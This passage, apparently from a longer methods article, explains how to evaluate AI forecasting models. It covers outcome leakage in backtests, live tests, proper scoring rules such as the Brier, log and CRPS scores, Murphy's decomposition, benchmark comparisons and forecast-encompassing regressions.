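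If the errors come from the settled questions, the models may have remembered some of the outcomes they were supposed to predict, because those questions closed before or close to the models' cutoffs. If they come from the open questions, the "error" is just the distance from the market price. Suppose the market price was 20% on all 1,000 questions in the running example. The average squared distance from the price would be 0.03 in the informed, half-informed and uninformed cases, so a model with private knowledge would score no better than one that is guessing. A model that copied the price would get a perfect zero. The result would then show that models with worse memories disagree with the market more, but not that they are wrong when they do.

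### Search results from after the forecast date

Many forecasting systems search the web, and backtests often rely on the search engine's date filter to keep later pages out. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They collected roughly 100 pages per question and used a language model to grade the leaks.

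| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page containing a major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since their official date. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database dated 2017 that listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried the wrong date. Sometimes a page revealed the outcome by omission, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

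The researchers then gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, different sets of these pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect across a normal question set would be smaller. An evaluator who compared only the scores with no pages and with major leaks would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the model's research.

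Search ranking is harder to fix. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. Each page may be old and unchanged, but a search engine whose ranking reflects later events can still put pages that hint at the outcome at the top.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report by the investment firm Bridgewater, contains the most detailed audit of a working system. The system runs several searches per question and combines the forecasts of several AI agents. One search with a cutoff of July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page.

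Researchers used a language model to flag search results that leaked the outcome, and checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. It had caught 16 leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. It flagged 236 results in a set of 4,411. Using the error rates from the hand check, the researchers estimated that about 1.65% of the results in that set leaked the outcome.

That estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the sample checked by hand but 5% of the full set, so the sample overstates the share of leaks the detector found. The detector missed leaks in 9 of the sample's 421 unflagged results. Applying that rate to the full set gives a total leak rate of about 3%.

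The leaks seem to have made little difference to the system's Brier score, which was 0.1159 before the researchers removed the forecasts the detector had flagged and 0.1161 afterwards. Those two scores cover slightly different sets of forecasts, because the researchers dropped the flagged ones instead of repeating them with clean pages. The score rose only to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags. This is good evidence that the obvious leaks did not produce the result, but leaks the detector missed or biased ranking could still have affected it.

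A low leak rate for one model may not hold for another, even with the same search tool. When Alur and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b in their system, it scored higher on a set of market questions than any other model they tried. They called the score "a mirage" after finding leaks in 17% of its searches, affecting 57% of the benchmark.

The leak rate per search result can also understate how many forecasts are affected. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) combine a date filter with a second model that checks each result before the forecaster sees it. They found leaks in 1.37% of the results that got through. Their system allows up to 20 results per attempt. If leaks were independent, about 24% of attempts using all 20 would include at least one leak. The real share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster on certain questions, and many leaks don't reveal the answer. Even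 so, an audit should report the share of questions affected as well as the share of results.

### Questions that give away their own answers

A model can sometimes work out the answer from the fact that the question is in the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 backtest includes the question with a known answer, that answer must be no.

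The same thing happens with long deadlines. If the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" has settled by 2024, the answer must be yes. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset had settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another. The base rate for these questions is 100%, however often civil wars have happened in the past.

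Questions written afterwards from news reports can also give away the outcome, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that without already knowing the answer. To see how much such wording gives away, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on part of the dataset. Without any news, the model got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

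An evaluator can avoid the deadline problem by keeping only questions that would have been settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer. The wording problem is harder to fix, and the safest course is to use questions that people wrote before the outcome.

### Live tests and tests without search

In a live test, the model forecasts events that have not happened yet, so no outcome can leak. Alur and colleagues ran one over seven nights in August 2025, giving their system 250 questions from open markets each night and blocking the main prediction-market sites. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On those, the system's Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. The market price scored 0.1111, but 64 questions are too few to establish such a small difference between the market and the system with search.

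The gap between 0.1002 and 0.3609 is strong evidence that the system's searches found useful information available at the time. In a backtest, a gain from search could come from legitimate news, leaked outcomes or both.

The size of the gap is less certain. Without search, the system scored worse than answering 50% every time would have (0.25), perhaps because its underlying model had seen no news for more than a year. The 64 markets are also an unusual group, since they closed within days. A market on whether an event will happen by December can normally close in August only if the event happens, so the group may have contained more sudden events than the full set. The system couldn't have known which markets would close early, so this is not leakage, but the scores may not carry over to the markets that stayed open. For the full set of 1,750 forecasts, the researchers measured only the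 distance from the market price, which cannot show whether the departures were right.

Switching search off also helps in a backtest, because it removes one source of leaks, web pages that reveal the outcome. If a model still beats the base rate on events after its release date, such pages cannot explain its advantage. But switching search off also removes legitimate news, so a poor score is weak evidence of how the model would do with search.

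| Test | What it rules out | What could still explain a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest without search | Leaks through web pages | Remembered outcomes, revealing questions |
| Backtest with a date filter only | Very little | Any kind of leakage |
| Backtest with a date filter, leak detector and audit | Most obvious leaks through web pages | Missed leaks, biased ranking, remembered outcomes, revealing questions |
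| Live test | Leakage of any kind | Luck, or copying other people's forecasts |

In a live test, the evaluator still has to store each forecast with its date and check that the event is undecided, because markets sometimes stay open after the result is public. A model that looks up the result can then beat a 20% base rate without any forecasting skill, though this is not leakage, since the result was available at the forecast date. The evaluator can usually catch such cases by comparing the forecast with the market price at the same moment.

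The main drawbacks of live testing are that it is slow and hard to repeat. A question about next year's election can't be scored until next year. A model released in March can't be included in a live test run in January, and the web will have changed by then too. Ma and colleagues argue that discarding settled questions wastes the work of writing them. A backtest can reuse those questions and score thousands of forecasts as soon as the model makes them. But Paleka and colleagues found that the period available for clean backtests was shrinking, as developers released models sooner after their cutoffs and replaced them faster. That leaves fewer usable questions, mostly about the near future.

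Saved copies of web pages are a compromise. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a collection stored before the outcomes occurred, which keeps out later edits. The model may still remember the outcomes, and the order of results can still leak them if a current search engine ranks the pages. Stored live forecasts are also valuable because they predate the outcomes, as the GPT-5.5 comparison showed, and an evaluator can start collecting them at any time.

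Because leakage usually improves scores, a backtest is more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. A model that can't beat the base rate in a backtest, even with possible help from leaks, is a poor candidate for months of live testing. If a model does beat the base rate, the evaluator still needs live forecasts before crediting it with private knowledge.

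## Scoring the forecasts against outcomes

Once the questions have resolved, the evaluator needs a scoring rule to turn the probabilities and outcomes into a single number. The choice of rule needs some care, because several plausible rules reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe.

### Rules that reward honest probabilities

Suppose a passenger thinks the 8:10 train has a 20% chance of being late, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the train is late, 0 if it is on time). If the passenger is right about the chance, a forecast of 20% gets a penalty of 0.8 on one morning in five and 0.2 on the other four, an average of 0.32. A forecast of 0% gets a penalty of 1 on one morning in five and 0 on the other four, an average of 0.20. The passenger therefore gets the lowest expected penalty by forecasting 0% instead of the 20% they believe.

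Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives them a worse expected score.

The Brier score is strictly proper. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

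p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast. The term before it is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so stating p gives the lowest expected score. The passenger who says 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.16, and one who says 0% can expect 0.20.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, is a common measure that fails this test. Paleka and colleagues advise against using it as the main measure. In the running example, answering "no" to all 1,000 questions is right 80% of the time. If 50% counts as a "yes", the informed model is also right 80% of the time (on 125 of its 250 bolder forecasts and 675 of the other 750), so its private knowledge doesn't raise its accuracy.

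### How the scores treat a confident mistake

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, or log score:

log score = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

The log score is measured in bits, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 1 bit whatever happens. The score is strictly proper because a forecaster who believes p but states f raises their expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero only if f equals p.

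The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. Suppose forecasters give different small probabilities that a bank will fail, and it then fails.

| Forecast that the bank would fail | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 13.3 bits |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

Moving from 1% to 0.01% adds 0.02 to the Brier score but doubles the log score.

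In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score because it can rank a forecaster who calls a fairly common event impossible above one who doesn't. In the paper's example, an event happens 10% of the time, one forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the first forecaster ranks higher. Under the log score, that forecaster gets an infinite penalty the first time the event happens.

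Whether this counts against the Brier score depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution will do so if the forecast is above a threshold that depends on the precaution's cost and the size of the loss it would prevent. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from bad decisions over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much weight as one of 50%.

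In Jewson's example, the 0% forecast misleads people whose thresholds are below 10%, and the 25% forecast misleads people whose thresholds are between 10% and 25%. The second range is wider, so the 0% forecast gets the better Brier score. This ranking makes sense if people's thresholds are spread evenly, but it is very bad for an insurer that cares mostly about rare disasters.

A single 0% forecast of something that happens makes the average log score infinite, however good the other forecasts are. The recorded outcome may also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an automated search tool settles the questions. They show that, with errors like these, keeping forecasts away from 0% and 100% can give a better log score than stating the true probability. They advise reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, since each has different faults.

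### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

A Brier score on its own doesn't show whether a forecaster lost points through ignorance or through badly stated probabilities. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

To use it, the evaluator puts questions with the same forecast into a group and finds the share of each group that came true.

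- Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its frequency.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the frequency for all questions, so it measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.
- Outcome uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the frequency for all questions, and it is the same for every forecaster.

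Both averages count each group in proportion to its size.

The formula follows from the proof above. Inside a group with forecast f and frequency p, the Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The average of the first term over the groups is the calibration error. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, call the average of the second term the refinement score. It measures how mixed the outcomes are inside the groups and equals outcome uncertainty minus resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to other proper scores.

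In the running example, the overall frequency is 20%, so outcome uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the informed case, 50% of the smaller group and 10% of the larger group come true, so resolution is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03. The calibration error is zero. The same calculation applies to the other cases.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
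|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.722 |
| Model, informed | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.602 |
| Model, half-informed | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.721 |
| Model, uninformed | 0.03 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.839 |

The constant forecast and the informed model are both perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone cannot show whether a forecast is informed. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a weather forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather.

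Real knowledge can even make calibration look worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each of them 1%, which is perfectly calibrated. A second gives 10% to five front-runners and 0.5% to the other 95. One of the five front-runners wins, a frequency of 20% rather than 10%, so the second forecaster has a calibration error of about 0.0005. But that forecaster's resolution of 0.0019 outweighs the error, giving a better Brier score of 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the forecaster who gave everyone 1%.

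A model's forecasts can tie with the base rate and still contain useful information, as the half-informed model's do. Its resolution lowers its Brier score by 0.0075, and its calibration error raises the score by the same amount. The two cancel out whenever the departures from the base rate are exactly twice as large as they should be. If the departures are larger than that, the model scores worse than the base rate despite having information the base rate leaves out. If the model had forecast 35% and 15% instead, its score would have been 0.1525. An evaluator who sees only the total of 0.16 would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the forecasts add no information to the base rate.

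Real forecasts take many different values, which complicates the split. If every forecast is unique, each group contains one question and its frequency is either 0% or 100%. The entire Brier score then counts as calibration error, and resolution is the highest possible, even for a model that guesses. Evaluators avoid this by grouping similar forecasts, such as everything from 10% to 20%, though the three parts then add up only approximately. Chance differences between the groups still inflate both calibration error and resolution. If an evaluator divided the 1,000 questions at random into ten equal groups, the apparent resolution would average about 0.0014.

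### Measuring improvement over a baseline

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some sets have more uncertain outcomes than others. In the Polymarket test, Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sports questions. The model may be better at forecasting weather, or the weather outcomes may have been more lopsided. If 15% of a set of questions settle "yes", a constant forecast of 15% scores 0.1275 without insight into the individual questions.

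Skill scores are meant to correct for this. The Brier skill score is:

skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A score of 0 means the model did as well as the baseline, 1 means it predicted every outcome correctly with certainty, and a negative score means it did worse than the baseline. Against a constant forecast of 20%, the model scores about 0.19 in the informed case, 0 in the half-informed case and −0.19 in the uninformed case.

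A skill score of 0.19 may be the best anyone can achieve, even though the scale runs to 1. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) simulated 1,000 events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and scored a forecaster who knew those probabilities exactly. Over 5,000 runs, the median Brier score was 0.166, and 95% of the scores fell between 0.154 and 0.179. Forecasting 50% for every event would score 0.25, so perfect knowledge of the probabilities gives a skill score of only about a third.

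Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, makes the same complaint about the top of the scale and adds that skill scores are biased in small samples. A skill score uses the ratio of the forecaster's error to the baseline's, and in a small sample luck affects the baseline's error. If luck halves that error, the ratio doubles, but if luck doubles it, the ratio falls only by half. For two equally good forecasters of a numerical quantity, Wheatcroft calculates that the expected skill score of one against the other is −0.25 with ten forecasts and −0.02 with 100, when it should be 0. Simulations with the Brier and log scores also showed a bias.

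Subtracting one score from the other avoids this bias. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Murphy showed, however, that for the Brier skill score the reward for misstating a probability becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Reporting the difference between the two scores on the same questions is therefore safer, with the skill score as a supplement.

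A difference in log scores also shows how much more probability one forecast gave to what happened. The informed model beats the constant 20% forecast by 0.12 bits per question, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 1.09 times as much probability (2 to the power 0.12 is 1.09). Wheatcroft points out that a skill score loses this information. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) reports a skill score for Brier but a plain difference for the log score, because the expected log score is the sum of the outcome's own uncertainty and a penalty for stating the wrong probability.

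With either method, scores still depend on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and uses the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125 overall. A forecaster who uses the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the other questions gets about 0.10 overall, and so looks better because lower scores are better. An evaluator who cares about rare events should report scores on those questions separately.

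### How often models have beaten a constant base rate

Two tests of language models used the share of "yes" outcomes in the test set as the baseline, and their results look very different. Li and colleagues used Polymarket questions that settled on or after 30 June 2025. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test with 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi that settled in October and November 2025. Of the Kalshi questions, 40% resolved "yes", and forecasting that rate every time scored about 0.24.

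| Model | Questions | Brier score | Advantage over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502, Polymarket | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,502, Polymarket | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152, Polymarket | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501, Polymarket | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,502, Polymarket | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,502, Polymarket | 0.234 | −0.018 |
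| Claude Opus 4.5 | 300, Kalshi | 0.227 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 300, Kalshi | 0.339 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 300, Kalshi | 0.346 | −0.11 |
| Kimi-K2 | 300, Kalshi | 0.347 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 (extended reasoning) | 300, Kalshi | 0.433 | −0.19 |

Nel concludes that most of the models did worse than the base rate and that extended reasoning harmed calibration. The benchmark's tables cast doubt on both conclusions. The prompt asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and then for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. It probably reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave, so the Brier score counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

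Two other figures also suggest that the number GPT-5.2 reported was its confidence in its answer, not the probability of "yes". Of the 104 questions on which it reported 90% or more, only 34% settled "yes", but its answers at that level of confidence were wrong only about 28% of the time. Both can be true only if many of those answers were "no". If so, the published tables imply a Brier score of roughly 0.25 for GPT-5.2 when the number is read as confidence in the answer, which is close to the base rate's 0.24 and well below 0.433.

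DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch to varying degrees. DeepSeek answered "no" 204 times but gave a probability below 50% only 42 times. Claude's figures roughly agree (191 and 177), so its score is probably sound. However, its advantage of 0.01 on 300 questions could easily be luck. Because of these mismatches, KalshiBench is weak evidence about whether the other four models could beat the base rate. Evaluators can catch such errors before scoring by checking that each "no" comes with a probability below 50%.

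The Polymarket results are more solid. All four Claude models beat the base rate by more than chance would explain, although the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions. At least 480 of Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 questions settled before its stated cutoff of January 2026, so its training data may have included some of the outcomes. If so, this didn't help much, since it did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the questions they shared.

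Li and colleagues also report Murphy's decomposition for Opus on the later questions:

0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193

The resolution of 0.034 is about the same as in the informed case and far above what random grouping would produce with this many questions. The calibration error of 0.012 cancelled about a third of the benefit from resolution. Opus therefore had more information than its advantage over the base rate suggests, though some of it may have come only from recognising which domain a question belonged to.

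The models in the Polymarket test had no search tool. They would probably have scored higher with one, since search helped a lot in the live test by Alur and colleagues. Developers have since released stronger models.

### When the forecast is a whole distribution

Some questions have a number as the answer, such as how many minutes late the 8:10 will be, and the forecast is a distribution over the answers. An evaluator can turn such a question into a yes-or-no question by picking a threshold, but that discards most of the forecast.

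Suppose two passengers both give an 80% chance that the train will be on time. One gives the remaining 20% to a delay of 15 minutes. The other gives 10% to a delay of 15 minutes and 10% to a delay of three hours. On the question "Will the train be more than ten minutes late?", both say 20%, so they always get the same Brier score.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

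CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most z, and y is the actual answer. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the answer was at most z and 0 otherwise. If the train arrives on time, the first passenger scores 0.6 minutes and the second 2.25, because the second also incurs a penalty at every threshold between 15 minutes and three hours. The score is proper, so if three-hour delays happen on 10% of such mornings, the second passenger will do better on average. CRPS always has the same unit as the answer, and for a deterministic forecast it equals the absolute error.

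The natural baseline is the historical distribution of the quantity being forecast. For the highest temperature in Seattle on 4 July, Gneiting and Raftery suggest a smoothed version of the local historical record for that date.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that scoring forecasts at one threshold instead of over the whole distribution can reverse a comparison between models. They showed 28 language models the state of a simulated strategy game and asked them to forecast quantities such as a nation's treasury or population. Each model gave five percentiles of its distribution, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers then compared the models' accuracy with their capability on standard benchmarks.

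At the longest horizon, more capable models tended to have worse CRPS. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.42 across all six question types, and −0.50 across the four in which the quantity often falls. When the researchers converted the forecasts for those four types into yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold and scored them with the Brier score, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50.

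The difference came from the upper end of the distributions. More capable models put their 90th percentile higher, in line with recent growth, so their CRPS was much worse when the growth stopped. Scoring at a single threshold near the middle did not show this, because that score is the same whether the 90th percentile is slightly too high or a thousand times too high. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics, which grow faster and faster before they collapse, but +0.61 in series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash, so crashes alone did not cause the problem.

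Measles records from 1928 to 1962 gave a similar result. Across 1,339 seasons from individual US states, not selected for severity, the correlation 20 weeks ahead was −0.41. But the models received only unlabelled numbers. In a comparison of 23 models, adding one sentence to explain that the series showed a communicable disease changed the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the subject also reversed the effect for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth was known to have ended, so those results don't show how often such failures happen in practice.

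These correlations show that a model can beat the base rate at one threshold and still be badly wrong about extreme outcomes. They compare models with each other, so they don't show that the more capable ones did worse than a historical baseline. Merrill and colleagues recommend using a score that covers the tails, or repeating the Brier score at several high thresholds. For the 8:10, an evaluator could ask for the chance of a delay of more than ten minutes, one hour and three hours, and compare each forecast with the base rate for that threshold.

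## Testing whether the departures carry information

The half-informed model and the base rate both have a Brier score of 0.16, even though the model's forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones. To detect that information, the evaluator has to compare the departures with the outcomes. If the departures carry information, events should happen more often than the baseline predicts when the model forecasts above it, and less often when the model forecasts below it.

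### The slope on the departure

For each question, the evaluator needs the departure, d, and the baseline's error, y − b, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The evaluator then fits a straight line through zero that predicts the baseline's error from the departure. Its slope is:

β = mean of (y − b)d ÷ mean of d²

The slope, β, measures how much of the model's departure from the baseline shows up in outcomes, on average. If the model's forecasts are 30 percentage points above the baseline and the events happen 15 points more often than the baseline predicted, β is 0.5.

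The slope also determines which forecast scores better. The model's error on a question is y − f, which equals (y − b) − d. Squaring it gives (y − b)² − 2(y − b)d + d². Averaging over all the questions, and replacing the mean of (y − b)d with β × mean d², gives:

Brier(baseline) − Brier(model) = (2β − 1) × mean d²

This is exact for any set of questions, even if the points don't lie near a line. A model therefore beats the baseline only if β is above one half. If β is positive but below one half, the departures are in the right direction but more than twice as large as they should be.

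An evaluator can keep the useful part of such departures by moving only some of the way from the baseline to the model. A blend b + wd, where w is the weight on the departure, improves on the baseline by (2wβ − w²) × mean d². The best weight is β itself, which gives:

gain from the best blend = β² × mean d²

In the running example, the 250 departures of 30 points and the 750 departures of 10 points give a mean d² of 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03.

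| Case | β | Model's gain over the baseline | Model's Brier score | Best blend | Blend's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 50% and 10% | 0.13 |
| Half-informed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 35% and 15% | 0.1525 |
| Uninformed | 0 | −0.03 | 0.19 | 20% and 20% | 0.16 |

Blending improves on the baseline at any positive weight on the model below 2β, so averaging the model with the baseline helps whenever β is above one quarter. A slope above 1 means the model's departures are too small, and a negative slope means they tend to point the wrong way.

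Even when nobody has calculated β, we can tell whether it is above or below one half by comparing a model's published score with that of the constant baseline. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, the four Claude models beat the baseline, so their slopes must have been above one half. Qwen2.5 7B did worse than the baseline, so its slope was below one half. Its departures could still have carried a good deal of information, or none at all.

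With 1,000 independent questions like those in the example, the estimated slope has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.08. The half-informed model's slope of 0.5 is about six standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence that its departures carry information, even though the Brier scores are tied. However, the measured gain from the best blend can't be negative on the questions used to calculate β, because β² can't be negative. The evaluator should therefore estimate the weight on one set of questions and score the blend on another.

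A slope can also be positive because the baseline is at the wrong level. For example, a model that always gives the new rate after a base rate has changed has a β of 1, although it can't tell one question from another. Adding a constant to the regression fixes this, because the constant absorbs any shift that applies to every question:

y − b = α + β × d + error

In the running example, the departures average zero, so the regression gives the same slope with or without a constant. When their average isn't zero, the regression without a constant explains the difference in Brier scores, and the one with a constant is the better test of knowledge about individual questions.

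### Forecast encompassing

Economists have used this kind of test for decades. They say one forecast encompasses another if it contains all the useful information in the other, so that blending the two doesn't improve on the first. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) traces the idea to Nelson in 1972 and to Granger and Newbold in 1973, who called such a forecast "conditionally efficient". In 1986 Chong and Hendry proposed encompassing tests to check large economic models for which the usual tests might be impractical.

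One forecast encompasses another when the best blend of the two gives the other no weight. The baseline encompasses the model if β is 0, and the model encompasses the baseline if β is 1. In the half-informed case, the best blend uses both, so neither encompasses the other. Economists also test whether two forecasts are equally accurate, which for Brier scores is the same as testing whether β is one half. In the half-informed case, that test would show no difference, while an encompassing test would show that the model adds information to the baseline.

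Encompassing tests come in three common versions:

| Version | Regression |
|---|---|
| Departure | y − b = α + β(f − b) |
| Chong and Hendry | y − b = α + βf |
| Unrestricted | y = α + β₁b + β₂f |

The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* explains the reasoning behind Chong and Hendry's version. A forecast's error is the information it failed to capture, so the test checks whether the rival forecast can predict that error.

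All three versions give the same slope on the model's forecast if the baseline is a single constant. They can disagree when the baseline varies between questions, as a market price does. Suppose an overconfident baseline gives 50% to 250 questions and 10% to 750, but 20% of the events in each group happen, and the model forecasts 20% every time. The slope on the departure is 1 because every departure corrects an error in the baseline, even though the model's forecast contains no information about individual questions. The unrestricted regression avoids this false positive, because a forecast that never changes adds no information beyond the constant α.

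Clements and Harvey found the same weakness in simulations. When forecasts left out a relevant variable and made poor use of the data they had, the departure version could indicate that a rival forecast added information when it did not. The departure version also raised too many false alarms when the forecasts came from models fitted to little data. With twice as many forecasts as observations for fitting, it falsely detected extra information about 14% of the time in large samples, instead of the intended 5%. The unrestricted version did not have this problem, though it also raised too many false alarms when there were few forecasts to test.

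An evaluator whose baseline varies should therefore run the unrestricted regression and check whether β₂ is above zero. The departure slope still helps explain the difference in scores.

### A version for rare events

Measuring departures in percentage points works badly when events are rare. Suppose the base rate is 1% on 10,000 questions, and a model departs from it by giving 4% to 1,000 of them and 40% to ten. The ten questions contribute 10 × 0.39² = 1.52 to the sum of squared departures and the thousand contribute 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.90, so the slope would depend mostly on ten outcomes.

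The alternative is to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of the event = log-odds(b) + β × [log-odds(f) − log-odds(b)]

The term in square brackets is the logarithm of the implied likelihood ratio. The slope now measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much of the evidence implied by the forecasts is borne out. The evaluator estimates it with logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. In the half-informed case the slope is about 0.51, close to the 0.5 from the ordinary version. In the rare-event example, if the forecasts are right, the thousand questions now carry nearly twice as much weight as the ten. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to cap them first.

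Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, used a similar test on recessions, which occupied 36 of the 420 months they forecast. Their method converts each economic indicator into a yes-or-no flag for unusual weakness before fitting a forecasting model. To test whether forecasts from models fitted to the original figures added information to their own, they regressed the outcomes on the log-odds of both forecasts.

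Three months ahead, their forecast had a coefficient of 0.630, while the forecast from a similar model fitted to the original figures had a coefficient of 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. Twelve months ahead, a more flexible model fitted to the original figures had a coefficient of 0.077 (p = 0.069), against 0.350 for theirs, so it may contain some useful information. The 36 months come from only four recessions, so a coefficient near zero is weaker evidence that a forecast adds nothing than the 420 months suggest.

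### Testing where the forecasts disagree

A single slope can hide which departures carry information. It weights each question by the square of its departure, so in the running example the 250 questions with 30-point departures get three-quarters of the weight. Suppose 50% of those 250 come true, matching the model's forecast, and 20% of the other 750 do, matching the baseline. The slope is then 0.75, and the blended forecast is 42.5% for the first group and 12.5% for the second. Both are wrong, even though one of the original forecasts was exactly right in each group.

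The evaluator should therefore also check the groups separately, starting with the questions where the model's forecast is far above the baseline. In the running example, these are the 250 questions that the model gave 50%.

| Share of the 250 that come true | What the outcomes refute |
|---|---|
| 50% | The baseline |
| 20% | The model |
| 35% | Both |

With 250 independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points, so these results are easy to tell apart.

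Checking each forecaster's calibration separately can miss a conflict between them. In the informed case, the constant forecast and the model are both calibrated, yet they disagree on every question. Their forecasts for the group of 250 are 30 points apart, so that group's outcome rate must be at least 15 points from one of them.

The model's own forecasts can define this group for testing because both forecasts are recorded before the outcomes. The group's outcome rate would still be a poor base rate, since it depends on which cases the model's forecasts select. The evaluator should choose the cutoff for "far above" in advance, as with the base rate.

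*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes a theoretical reason to compare forecasters with each other. In 2003, Sandroni proved that if a test of a single forecaster always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can also pass it. Tests that compare two forecasters can do better. One such test, Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration, checks the outcomes for each pair of forecasts, such as all the questions on which one forecaster said 20% and the other said 50%.

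### Correcting forecasts until they agree

Comparing two forecasters also shows how to improve them. Roth and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Reconcile, which uses two sets of forecasts for the same questions, along with the outcomes.

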